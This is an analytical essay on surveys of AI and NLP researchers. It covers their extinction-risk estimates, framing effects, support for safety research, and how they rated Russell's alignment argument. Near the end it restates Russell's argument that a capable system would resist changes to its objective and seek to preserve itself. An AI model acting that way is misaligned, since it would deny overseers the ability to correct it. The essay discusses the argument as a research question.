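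The order of the questions may matter more. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, people who got the occupation questions estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over, and estimated a date for that. The question about full automation of labour came after these. By then each respondent had a hard case in mind, and full automation can't come before the hardest case. In 2023, the occupations named as among the last were most often in computing or mathematics, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77. Respondents who got the HLMI question weren't asked to name a hard case, and it is easy to accept "every task" without thinking of a particular one.

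If that is the explanation, the later dates may reflect more careful thought, and the widely quoted HLMI dates may be earlier than researchers would give on reflection. But thinking of one difficult example could equally make people too pessimistic about the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known limitations of expert surveys.

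A change in question format that should have made no difference was enough to double the predicted time until an event, so it would be unwise to conclude much from the difference between median extinction estimates of 5% and 10%.

### Whether 5% means 5%

An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) suggests that the percentages could even be wrong by a factor of thousands or millions. Grace and colleagues describe it as an extreme example of a framing effect. College graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then gave their answer as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Lowering 5% by six orders of magnitude gives 1 in 20 million.

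The AI Impacts respondents had no such help. Their answer box in 2022 had a percent sign beside it and no examples, so a chance as small as 1 in 20 million was awkward to enter. If researchers behave like those graduates, we can learn very little from the 5% about how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Grace doubts that respondents who answered 5% really meant less than 1%. She argues that someone with a tiny probability in mind would write 0% or 1%. She also notes that many respondents gave answers like 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if these were all failed attempts to express a tiny probability. It would also be odd if the high answers were sincere and only those around 5% were not.

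She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if others replicate it, the low numbers may not be the accurate ones. Examples such as lightning strikes might help people think about small probabilities, or they might suggest that a small probability is the expected answer. Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the answer format together, so their result alone can't show which change caused the effect.

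Her last argument is that people who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. They have had time to compare AI with other unlikely dangers, so if comparison lowered the estimates, theirs should be lower. This is the weakest of her replies, because people who find a danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so their high estimates could have come before the thinking.

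Together, the replies make it unlikely that the 5% just means "practically zero", but they do not show that researchers would give the same figure if the question were worded differently. A survey could test this by giving a random half of respondents the lightning odds and the "1 in X" format. The graduates' experiment is a good reason to run this test on researchers. Grace and colleagues suggest that their training with numbers might protect researchers from the effect of wording, and the test would check that.

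*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey whose organisers gave the general version to an audience at Harvard, but added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" and replaced the empty box with ranges to choose from. Before the event, the median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%, far above the researchers' 5%. The organisers list both changes among the likely reasons for the gap. They also mention that the audience had chosen to attend, and that AI had advanced for more than two years in between. With so many differences, the effect of the ranges can't be isolated.

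### Extinction, disempowerment and "extremely bad"

Even a respondent who means exactly 5% may not mean a 5% chance of literal extinction, since the extinction questions also cover disempowerment. Grace explains that AI Impacts chose the broader wording because it was interested in any future that is effectively the end of humanity, whether or not some people are still alive. A respondent who puts 1% on extinction and 4% on a world in which machines make every important decision would answer 5%, as would one who puts all 5% on extinction.

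For some purposes the distinction between extinction and disempowerment hardly matters, since either would be a reason to be careful. But Grace warns that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because the word brings different causes to mind. People who hear "extinction" may picture an engineered virus or a war. Disempowerment could happen without any violence, for example if governments and companies handed AI systems one decision after another until nobody could take them back.

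The "extremely bad" category is even vaguer. A dictator who used AI to rule forever would fit it better than he would fit the extinction questions, because a human would still hold power and the species would not have lost it to machines. On this reading, the extinction questions should get lower answers because they are narrower. Their answers should also be lower because they don't assume that HLMI will ever exist, whereas the five-outcome question does.

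The 2023 answers went the other way. The mean was 16.2% for the general version of the extinction question, against 9% for "extremely bad". The gap can't come from asking different people, because nearly everyone answered both the five-outcome question and one of the extinction questions. It may be partly because some respondents thought AI much weaker than HLMI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a weapon. The layout may also have contributed. In the five-outcome question, every point given to "extremely bad" has to come from one of the other four outcomes. A respondent with no firm opinion who spreads 100% evenly over the five boxes puts 20% in each. Given a single box, the same person might think only of "it happens" and "it doesn't", and write 50%. The extinction questions also came near the end, after the questions about AI safety, when the dangers were fresher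 in respondents' minds.

None of this explains why the gap was so small a year earlier. In 2022, with much the same layout, the mean was 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general extinction question. By 2023 the first had fallen by 5 points and the second had risen slightly. If researchers had become less worried about catastrophe in general, both should have fallen. The general question had only 149 answers in 2022, so chance could have masked a drop of two or three points, but is unlikely to have masked a drop of five. The fall in the "extremely bad" figure is therefore doubtful evidence that researchers thought extinction less likely in 2023 than in 2022.

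## What language researchers said about catastrophe, and what they expected colleagues to say

In the NLP survey, conducted in May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues gave respondents opinionated statements, such as the claim that the field focuses too much on scaling up its models. Respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" and didn't have to enter a probability. This avoids the trouble people have with small percentages, but it leaves them more room to differ over what a statement means.

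The scale has no neutral middle because the team wanted people to pick a side. They told anyone with even a slight preference to use one of the weak answers, so "depends, leaning negative" counts as "weakly disagree". People who couldn't choose could answer that they knew too little about the issue, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. The published percentages exclude these people and combine "agree" with "weakly agree", so 58% agreement means that 58% of those who took a side agreed at least weakly.

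After each group of statements, respondents predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each one. "Colleagues" meant everyone with at least two papers at the main ACL venues in the previous three years. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team averaged the midpoints, so a choice of 20–40% counted as 30%.

### How a field can misjudge its own opinion

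Researchers rarely find out what their whole field thinks. They hear from people in their own lab, invited speakers and whoever posts most on social media, none of whom are a random sample. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who ran the PhilPapers Surveys, suggest that the received wisdom in a field may rest on what most people *think* most people think, an argument that Michael and colleagues borrow. A mistaken belief about colleagues' views can reinforce itself. A young researcher who believes that her colleagues look down on a topic may avoid it for fear of a bad review, and her silence makes the topic look even less popular.

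PhilPapers found that philosophers were wrong about the leading view among their colleagues on four of thirty questions. Grace (2016) mentioned this finding when inviting people to predict the answers to that year's survey of machine learning researchers.

Researchers could plausibly make the same kind of error about catastrophe from AI. If four in ten privately took the possibility seriously but each assumed that hardly anyone else did, they might rarely bring it up, and it would look like a fringe concern. A few prominent worriers could also lead researchers to overestimate how many of their colleagues were worried.

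### Who took part

The NLP survey was open to anyone, whereas AI Impacts wrote to named researchers. The NLP survey's organizers emailed the ACL's membership list, handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin, and posted on Twitter, Slack and the Chinese app WeChat. They also personally invited 568 of the most prolific authors. They promised to donate $10 for each response to a charity of the respondent's choice.

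Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had the two recent papers required for eligibility. The results below cover only those 327. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 people who met that requirement, so the survey reached about 5% of them. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw an advertisement for the survey.

The sample overrepresented the United States, which was home to 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members. Asia and the Pacific had 8% of respondents and 26% of members. About ten people in China responded, despite extra efforts to reach researchers there. Most respondents worked in universities, 41% were faculty members or senior managers, and 76% used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. The largest group, 37%, had heard about the survey on Twitter.

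The team decided against reweighting the answers to correct for this. They had no reliable figures on who the 6,323 were, and giving more weight to a handful of Asian respondents would mostly have amplified noise. The regional imbalance alone probably could not have changed the results much. If researchers in Asia and the Pacific were 20 percentage points less likely than everyone else to agree with a statement, raising their share of the sample from 8% to 26% would lower overall agreement by less than 4 points (0.18 × 20).

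Self-selection is a bigger worry, because its effect can't be calculated from the answers. With a random sample of 327, the margin of error for a result near 36% would be about 5 points either way. But people who enjoy arguing about AGI may have been more eager than others to take a survey about controversies, whether because they feared AGI or because they were tired of hearing about it.

### The four statements, and the predictions

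One group of statements was about AGI and major risks. The table lists them in shortened form, with the share of respondents who agreed and the average share they predicted would agree, as Michael and colleagues report.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how AGI might develop, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
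| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

Among respondents who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% saw recent work as a step towards it, compared with 37% of those who didn't. However, 23% of respondents thought AI could plausibly transform society but disagreed that AGI should be a priority. These views are compatible, since someone can expect machines to upend the labour market without thinking that AGI is a useful idea.

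On three of the four statements, the average prediction was within two percentage points of the result. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community has a good sense of how controversial AGI is, and advise researchers on both sides not to take their own position for granted when they write for colleagues. The advice is reasonable, but the close match is weaker evidence than it appears that researchers know their colleagues' views. If every respondent had picked one of the five ranges at random, the average prediction would have been 50%, which is 7 or 8 points from the actual results on the two AGI statements. The team raises a similar possibility, that people who are unsure tend to choose answers near the middle.

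The prediction for the catastrophe statement is more impressive, because 37% is well below what random guessing would give. Even so, errors must have cancelled out. If all the respondents had known that 36% would agree, they would have chosen the range 20–40%, and the average prediction would have been its midpoint, 30%. An average of 37% could mean, for example, that 65% of them chose the correct range and 35% chose the next one up, or that the guesses were scattered much more widely.

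Individual respondents' predictions of what their colleagues thought were often far off, even where the average of all the predictions was nearly perfect. Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by their stated confidence in their predictions and calculated each group's average error across the whole survey. The "slightly confident" group was the most accurate, with an average error of 18.5 points, and the "completely confident" group was the least accurate, with an average error of 20.9 points. Someone who always picked the correct range would never have been off by more than 10 points.

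Respondents most clearly underestimated their colleagues' agreement on the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, where it was 16 points higher than predicted. But they underestimated support for other popular opinions by similar amounts. They predicted that 71% would expect NLP research to have a good effect on the world, and 87% did. They predicted that 65% would say the field cared too much about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, and 88% did. The 16-point gap may just reflect the usual tendency to guess too close to 50%.

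Respondents' largest error was to overestimate their colleagues' faith in scale. They predicted that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. The same pull toward the middle may explain much of this gap, since 47% is close to half. Their average prediction of how many colleagues found a catastrophe plausible was about right, at least when compared with the views of those who answered the survey.

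A gap between how people expect others to answer and how they do answer can sometimes help identify the correct answer to a factual question. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Those who know it is Canberra also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect to be outnumbered, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. "No" then gets more votes than the crowd predicted, which marks it as the better answer even if most people say yes. Michael and colleagues mention this rule but don't treat the answers it picks as true, because it has a mixed record on predictions about the future. It wouldn't help with the catastrophe statement anyway, because agreement and predicted agreement were one point apart.

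### What the 36% measures

Among the NLP researchers who took a side, 36% agreed with the statement. That figure is not their estimate of the chance of disaster, so it can't be compared with the 5% median from the AI Impacts surveys, which is a probability. On each statement, fewer than 20% of the 327 respondents avoided taking a side, so at least 29% of all respondents must have agreed with this one.

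Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may take "plausible" to mean "possible" and others "likely", so we can't tell from the 36% figure how likely those who agreed thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of a catastrophe might agree with the statement because she thinks 1% is too much to dismiss, while a colleague who sees a 15% chance might disagree because he reserves "plausible" for things he considers likely.

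The statement also covers only "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems". A terrorist who used a model to help design a virus would be making the decisions himself, so someone who feared only that kind of disaster should have disagreed. Some respondents commented that an AI system doesn't make decisions at all, because everything it does goes back to the people who chose its training data, its design and where to use it. Someone with this view could be very worried about AI and still reject the statement.

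Nuclear war is a very high threshold, but it falls short of extinction. Felton (2022), in *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, missed this distinction when he wrote that a significant proportion of a field believed AI could lead to "humanity's destruction". In his headline, he also attributed the view to AI researchers in general rather than NLP researchers. The following spring, after a Stanford report had brought the figure back into the news, Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, attributed the opinion in his headline to "a third of researchers".

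The team meant the comparison with nuclear war as a measure of size, but some respondents took it as the scenario. They called the idea of AI starting a nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would ever hand a machine the "big red button". Others thought that if tensions between two countries were high, an error in an AI that supplied just one minor warning signal could be catastrophic. These two groups disagreed about military command, so we may learn little from their answers about what they thought of other dangers.

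The example of the faulty warning signal requires no AGI, only a system that people trust more than they should. The other answers suggest that this kind of worry was common. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. They labelled the group containing the other three statements in the table "Concern about Fast Progress". The catastrophe statement was prominent in a different group, "Deep Learning Pessimism", along with the opinions that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value and that work on explaining how models reach their answers is on the wrong track. Someone with these views might fear AI because it works badly. This evidence is weak because the group accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in the answers, and people who agreed with any of the four statements in the table were still more likely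 to agree with the others.

Answers to strongly worded statements may also reflect something other than belief, and the team suggests that these lie somewhere between sincere opinion and signalling. Respondents who recognised the catastrophe statement as the slogan of a familiar camp could have agreed or disagreed to show which side they were on. The wording could also have affected the answers, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys. One way to check is to give half the respondents the opposite statement, that such a catastrophe is *not* plausible, and see whether about 64% agree. The team considered negated statements but rejected them because they would have complicated the analysis.

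### Whether the figure understates concern

Some respondents wrote that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% is an underestimate of the share who are "seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI systems". They are surely right about negative impacts in general, because a researcher who expects AI to cause mass unemployment or entrench police states has serious concerns that she could not express by agreeing with the statement.

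Respondents who commented that nuclear war was too strong a comparison would presumably have found extinction stronger still, so a statement about extinction might well have got less than 36% agreement. That figure may understate worry about AI and overstate worry about the end of humanity.

### Women and minority respondents

Agreement with the catastrophe statement was higher among the 81 women who responded, at 46%, and higher still among the 85 respondents who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP, at 53%. If both groups were as likely as everyone else to take a side, agreement must have been about 33% among respondents who were not women and about 30% among those who did not identify as a minority.

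Michael and colleagues suggest that members of these groups are more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has already harmed them disproportionately. They also suggest that minority respondents may expect powerful AI to hurt minorities before it hurts everyone else. Both explanations are guesses, because the survey had no question about respondents' reasons. The second also fits the survey's wording poorly, because a harm that falls mainly on minorities would rarely be as bad as a nuclear war.

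The two results may partly reflect the same people, because respondents decided for themselves whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority, and women, who made up a quarter of the sample, could reasonably have said yes. The groups are also small, so even in a random sample the margin of error around the 53% would be about 11 points. The correlation between minority status and agreement was statistically significant but weak, at 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so minority status would have been little help in predicting a respondent's answer.

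Still, men in the majority group were less likely than others in this sample to find an AI catastrophe plausible, which is some evidence against the view that they are the main group who fear one.

### Respondents who were worried and optimistic

According to Michael and colleagues, 23% of respondents agreed both that an AI catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would have a good effect on the world in future. However, respondents who expected a good effect were less likely to find a catastrophe plausible (32%) than the other respondents (60%).

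If 87% expected a good effect and 32% of them also found a catastrophe plausible, the share holding both opinions should be 28% (0.87 × 0.32), but the reported figure is 23%. The 23% is probably a share of all 327 respondents, including those who took no side on one of the statements. If so, at least 23 in every 36 people who found a catastrophe plausible, or 64%, also thought that their field would do more good than harm.

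To explain this, the team suggests that respondents may have thought a catastrophe plausible but unlikely, or may have expected benefits large enough to outweigh the danger. A simpler possibility is that respondents were judging different fields, since the optimistic statement was about NLP research and the catastrophe statement was about AI and machine learning in general. A researcher who builds translation systems could think her own field does good while fearing what someone else's targeting software might do.

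## Support for giving safety research more priority

In both 2019 and 2022, more than two thirds of the researchers who responded wanted AI safety research to have more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Some of this support probably came from the question being easy to agree with.

Respondents in 2016 and 2022 read a definition of AI safety research, then chose one of five answers on how much society should prioritise it compared with the present. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote a new definition and offered five answers plus "I don't know". The 2016 and 2022 figures below come from AI Impacts, and the 2019 figures come from the 284 people whom Zhang and colleagues asked.

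| Answer | 2016 | 2019 (different definition) | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 30% | 33% |
| I don't know | not an option | 3% | not an option |
| More or much more | 49% | 68% | 69% |

The shares for the two highest answers in 2022 add up to 68% in the table but 69% in AI Impacts' summary because of rounding. Zhang and colleagues' preprint gives the 2016 share as 47%, but the journal version gives 49%, which matches AI Impacts' figure.

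Between 2016 and 2022, the share answering "much more" rose by 19 points and the share answering "about the same" fell by 18, while "more" stayed at 35%. It seems likelier that 18 people in every hundred moved from "about the same" to "more" and 19 others from "more" to "much more" than that nearly a fifth of the field moved two steps at once. The share who wanted safety research to have less priority fell only from 13% to 11%, so the new supporters seem to have come mostly from the group that had been content with things as they were.

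### Two definitions of AI safety research

| | 2016 and 2022 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the research | Minimising the potential risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving their capabilities | Making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends |
| Examples | Making algorithms easier to interpret, for the sake of safety; long-term existential risks; formal verification for AI; policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI | Making algorithms easier to interpret; robustness to distributional shifts and adversarial inputs; making behaviour match the operator's true intentions |
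| Who should prioritise it | Society | The tech industry, the academic field and governments, for instance |

Interpretability research is the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. A distributional shift occurs when a system receives data unlike its training data, as when a self-driving car trained in California drives through snow. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to fool the system, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it.

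Each definition covers some work that the other excludes. An engineer who teaches a self-driving car to recognise pedestrians in snow is doing safety research by the 2019 definition, but probably not by the older one. The older definition excludes safety gains that come from greater capability, and a car that copes with snow is above all a more capable car. A policy researcher who studies how to spread the benefits of AI counts only under the older definition. Work to prevent misuse also fits the older definition much better, because an AI system that helps a terrorist is behaving in accordance with its operator's intentions.

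The most important difference for existential risk is that the list of examples used in 2016 and 2022 mentions it, alongside interpretability, and the 2019 list doesn't. The last 2019 example, about the operator's true intentions, is close to the alignment problem, but a respondent could read it as being about chatbots that misunderstand instructions. Someone who thought talk of extinction was silly would dislike seeing it in the older list but would find little to object to in the 2019 definition.

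Zhang and colleagues changed the definition after consulting machine learning researchers who worked on AI safety. The new definition may well describe most of those researchers' work better, but the change made the answers hard to compare with those from 2016.

### Which years can be compared

The comparison between 2016 and 2022 is fair because both surveys used the same wording and went to authors at the same two conferences. The 20-point rise is also too large to attribute to chance. Even if only 100 people had answered the question each year, a gap that size would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

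This does not necessarily mean that individual researchers changed their minds. To check, AI Impacts gave people who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 the same questions they had answered before, so that it could compare each person's answers over time. Its published results for 2022 don't include this comparison.

The 2019 figure doesn't belong in the series. Zhang and colleagues write that their result shows "significant growth" in support since 2016, but add that the different definitions may have caused the difference. They repeat both the claim and the caveat in a shorter version of the paper from 2022. If leaving existential risk out of the definition could by itself have raised support by 19 points, the result is not evidence of growth. AI Impacts says that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own, because Zhang's team reworded so many questions.

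The difference in definitions affects when support seems to have risen. Taken as a single series, 49%, 68% and 69% suggest that support rose before the autumn of 2019 and that GPT-3 and later developments made no difference. But if the milder definition added 10 points, the old wording would have produced 58% in 2019, and support would have grown steadily over the six years. The published figures fit both explanations. A survey could settle this by giving each definition to a random half of its respondents.

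A smaller difference is that the 2019 survey offered "I don't know" as an answer and AI Impacts did not. Eight of the 284 respondents in 2019 chose it, and excluding them raises the share who wanted more priority slightly, to 70%.

AI Impacts' survey of October 2023 is easier to compare with the earlier ones, because it kept nearly all their questions. According to the project's social media summary of January 2024, reproduced by the news site DailyAI, about 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, practically the same as in 2022. This is a little surprising, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, two widely publicised open letters had warned about the dangers of AI, and researchers had brought their forecasts for HLMI forward by 13 years. If fear of powerful AI arriving soon were the main reason for wanting more safety research, one would expect support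 to have grown.

Support may have grown in a way the question doesn't measure. Governments and companies were paying far more attention to AI safety by late 2023, so a respondent who answered "more" then was asking for more than this higher level. The share could therefore be 70% in both years even if people had come to think there should be considerably more safety research.

The December 2024 survey should also extend the series, but AI Impacts' announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no figure for this question.

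### More than what

The question is about a change from the current level, which each respondent has to guess. Two researchers who agree that 5% of AI research should be about safety would answer differently if one thinks the current figure is 2% and the other thinks it is 10%. The first would answer "more" and the second "less".

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory later searched a database of more than 260 million publications and found that about 2% of the AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). Semafor, another news site, reports that the team used a broad definition of safety that was not limited to existential risks. A count of papers on existential risk alone would have been lower. Semafor adds that the term had recently expanded to cover problems such as bias, a change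 that some people in the field welcomed and others criticised.

If the true level was near 2%, respondents who chose "more" could have wanted as little as 3% or as much as 30%. Choosing "much more" gives some indication of how strongly they felt, but respondents had no common scale for that option either.

The changing baseline also makes it harder to compare 2016 with 2022. If safety research became a bigger part of the field in those years, people whose views on its proper share had not changed would have been less likely to ask for more, so the real shift in opinion would have been larger than 20 points. But AI research as a whole was growing fast, and respondents who thought safety work was falling behind might have asked for more in 2022 only to restore the balance of 2016.

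### What respondents would have given up

The question didn't specify what would get less priority if safety research got more, and respondents didn't have to say. It is easy to approve of something that appears to require no sacrifice. Respondents may also have had a mild incentive to say yes, since many machine learning researchers could work on interpretability and verification, and money for safety research would go partly to people like them. This can't explain why support rose after 2016, though, because the incentive already existed then.

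In another question of the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues did tell respondents to take into account the burden of a practice, "e.g., in terms of researcher time". The practice was pre-publication review, in which lead and senior authors spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing work that might do harm, with a real possibility of withholding some of it. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should adopt it, but only 20% agreed strongly. Those who wanted more priority for safety research were more likely to agree, so the answers about priority do seem to reflect some willingness to be inconvenienced, though an hour's discussion is only a small inconvenience.

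Support looks much lower when the question compares safety research with other research. In 2022, only 27% of AI Impacts' respondents thought that working on Russell's alignment problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. This doesn't contradict the 69% who supported giving safety research more priority, because Russell's problem is only one part of safety research. But it does suggest that answers depend heavily on whether the question names an alternative.

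Researchers agreed less about slowing AI down, a way of reducing the risk that would require much greater sacrifices. Grace and colleagues report "broad agreement" in 2023 that research on minimising risks should have more priority, but disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The 70% figure is therefore not evidence that respondents supported a pause.

### Safety research without fear of extinction

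A respondent can want more safety research for reasons unrelated to extinction. For example, interpretability research might help a hospital that uses AI to read scans understand why the software flagged one of them. Someone with only this use in mind could sincerely answer "much more" under either definition.

In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, but only 48% gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad", a chance of 10% or more. So at least 21% wanted more priority while putting the chance of that outcome below 10%, assuming the random subset who got the priority question resembled the rest. The real share is probably higher, since 21% is the figure if all of the 48% also wanted more priority.

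These people may have wanted more safety research because of a small chance of disaster, because of everyday faults, or because of both. A 3% chance of human extinction would be an excellent reason to do more research on preventing it, and many people would say the same of 0.1%. To find out which reasons they had, a survey would have to ask for them directly or ask about each kind of safety research separately.

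A 2019 result suggests that support did not depend much on knowing the field. Zhang and colleagues scored the priority answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", and compared them with how familiar people said they were with AI safety research, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each extra point of familiarity went with a rise of only 0.1 in the priority score, which was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Their model predicted a score of 0.7 for someone hearing of AI safety research for the first time and 1.1 for a specialist who had worked on it, where 1 means "more".

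This support may mean either that the case for safety research is obvious enough for an outsider to see at once, or that people approve of anything described as robust, trustworthy and obedient. The 2019 wording makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, since few engineers would oppose making systems robust and trustworthy.

Gender made more difference than familiarity. With workplace and region held constant, men scored about half a point lower than women and people of other genders, and this difference did remain significant after the correction. Since 91% of participants were men, the estimate for everyone else is based on very few people. The difference is consistent with the NLP survey, though, in which women were more likely than other respondents to find an AI catastrophe plausible.

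### How alignment ranked among other problems

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage particular challenges carefully in the next ten years. Each respondent rated five challenges, chosen at random from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The team compared the ratings with those of 2,000 American adults who had answered similar questions in 2018.

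One of the items was to "make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which the paper calls value alignment. The table compares it with some of the other items.

| Challenge | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical failures of AI systems | 2.57 | 2.47 |
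| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Unemployment caused by technology | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Competition between the US and China | 1.77 | 2.52 |

Value alignment ranked tenth of the 13 among researchers and sixth among the public. The gap of 0.20 between the groups is statistically significant, and it could be taken to mean that people who understood the technology were less worried about alignment than people who didn't.

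About half of the 0.20 gap arises because researchers gave lower ratings in general. Their average across all 13 challenges was 2.40, compared with 2.54 for the public. Without competition with China, which researchers rated far below everything else, the averages are 2.45 and 2.55, a difference of 0.10. The rest of the gap is specific to alignment. The public also hardly distinguished between the challenges. Its highest and lowest ratings were only 0.15 apart, compared with 0.82 for researchers, so sixth place among the public means very little.

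Researchers rated value alignment 0.22 below critical failures of AI systems. The questionnaire's examples of such failures were a power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash. Both items are about AI systems doing something their makers didn't want, but value alignment is described as a general aim and critical failures as recognisable accidents. Researchers may have felt more strongly about accidents they could picture, or thought "human values" too vague for anyone to manage.

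The wording allows other explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the low rating for competition with China may come from people who thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments would help by trying to manage it. The same could be true of alignment, which a researcher might see as a technical problem for people like herself. She might also see it as a serious problem, but not one for the next ten years.

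Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave value alignment an average rating of 2.51, about the same as the American public. The average was 2.18 among those with degrees from North America and 2.23 among those with degrees from Europe. Each average comes from only 36 to 55 people, so the differences are uncertain. Researchers in universities and in industry gave almost identical ratings.

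The 2019 respondents ranked alignment below biased courts, unsafe cars and leaked data when given a list of problems, but its score of 2.18 was still above 2, which stood for "somewhat important". Most of them also wanted more safety research, a category that explicitly included matching a system's behaviour to its operator's intentions.

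## How well researchers knew the alignment arguments, and what they made of them

A researcher can want more safety research without knowing the arguments that advanced AI is an existential risk. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity with AI safety research, a broader subject than those arguments. After reading the survey's definition of it, respondents rated their familiarity on a slider from 0 (hearing of the concept for the first time) to 4 (having worked on it, for instance). The average was about 2.2, with 3% choosing 0, 25% choosing 1, 32% choosing 2, 25% choosing 3 and 15% choosing 4.

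The definition included making systems robust to adversarial inputs, so an engineer who had spent three years stopping doctored road signs from fooling a car could truthfully choose 4 without ever having heard the argument that AI might end humanity. The definition also made 0 an unlikely answer, since most people who publish at machine learning conferences had presumably heard of work on robust or interpretable algorithms.

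Of the 97 researchers Vael Gates interviewed in early 2022, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In the Stanford talk that June, Gates (2022) said that people who knew the term could not necessarily define it, and that very few knew the details of the two arguments at the centre of the interviews. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were openly trying to build AGI, had heard of alignment. Others who had heard of it had seen the word on Twitter or had a colleague who worked on it. Many of the researchers who judged these arguments in 2022 were therefore probably giving a first reaction.

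### Russell's argument as respondents read it

AI Impacts printed Stuart Russell's argument in its 2022 survey and followed it with three questions, so respondents didn't need to know the argument beforehand.

Russell is concerned with machines that make high-quality decisions, not with "spooky emergent consciousness". He measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. A machine can become very good at finding the actions with the highest expected utility even if the scores reflect nothing people value.

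He then claims that the utility function may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources.

The last step is mathematical and concerns the variables that the objective leaves out. Suppose a hospital's planning system divides a nurse's 16 waking hours into *w* hours of work and *r* hours of rest. The objective counts only the patients she sees, at two an hour. Since *w* + *r* = 16, the objective is 2*w*, or 32 − 2*r*, so the best plan by this measure contains no rest. The same would be true if each hour of rest reduced the total by only a hundredth of a patient, because any reduction is enough when nothing in the objective counts in favour of rest. If rest made no difference to the number of patients, the objective would give no reason to reduce it, and Russell accordingly writes that this happens "often" rather than always.

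A hospital manager would notice the exhausted nurse and add rest to the objective. The claim about self-preservation matters because it casts doubt on whether people could fix a badly written objective this way. A system that scores outcomes by the number of patients seen will expect a lower score if someone changes its objective, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

Respondents could therefore accept most of the passage without fearing a catastrophe. It contains no mention of extinction, only the claim that the solution the system finds may be "highly undesirable". Respondents could also agree that it points to an important problem without believing that AI will probably kill everyone.

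### Important and hard, but seldom the best use of time

AI Impacts asked respondents whether the argument pointed at an important problem. It also asked them to compare that problem with other problems in AI, both in how valuable it was to work on today and in how hard it was.

| Importance | Share | Value of work on it today | Share | Difficulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | Much less valuable | 10% | Much easier | 5% |
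| Not an important problem | 14% | Less valuable | 30% | Easier | 9% |
| Moderately important | 24% | As valuable | 33% | As hard | 29% |
| Very important | 37% | More valuable | 19% | Harder | 31% |
| Among the most important in the field | 21% | Much more valuable | 8% | Much harder | 26% |

Among respondents, 58% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems. But only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on than other problems, and 40% thought it was less valuable.

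The figures don't show that many researchers contradicted themselves, because the 40% who thought the work less valuable could all be among the 42% who considered the problem moderately important at most. If the same people answered both questions, though, at least 31% of respondents (58 minus 27) called the problem very important without thinking it a better thing to work on than the alternatives.

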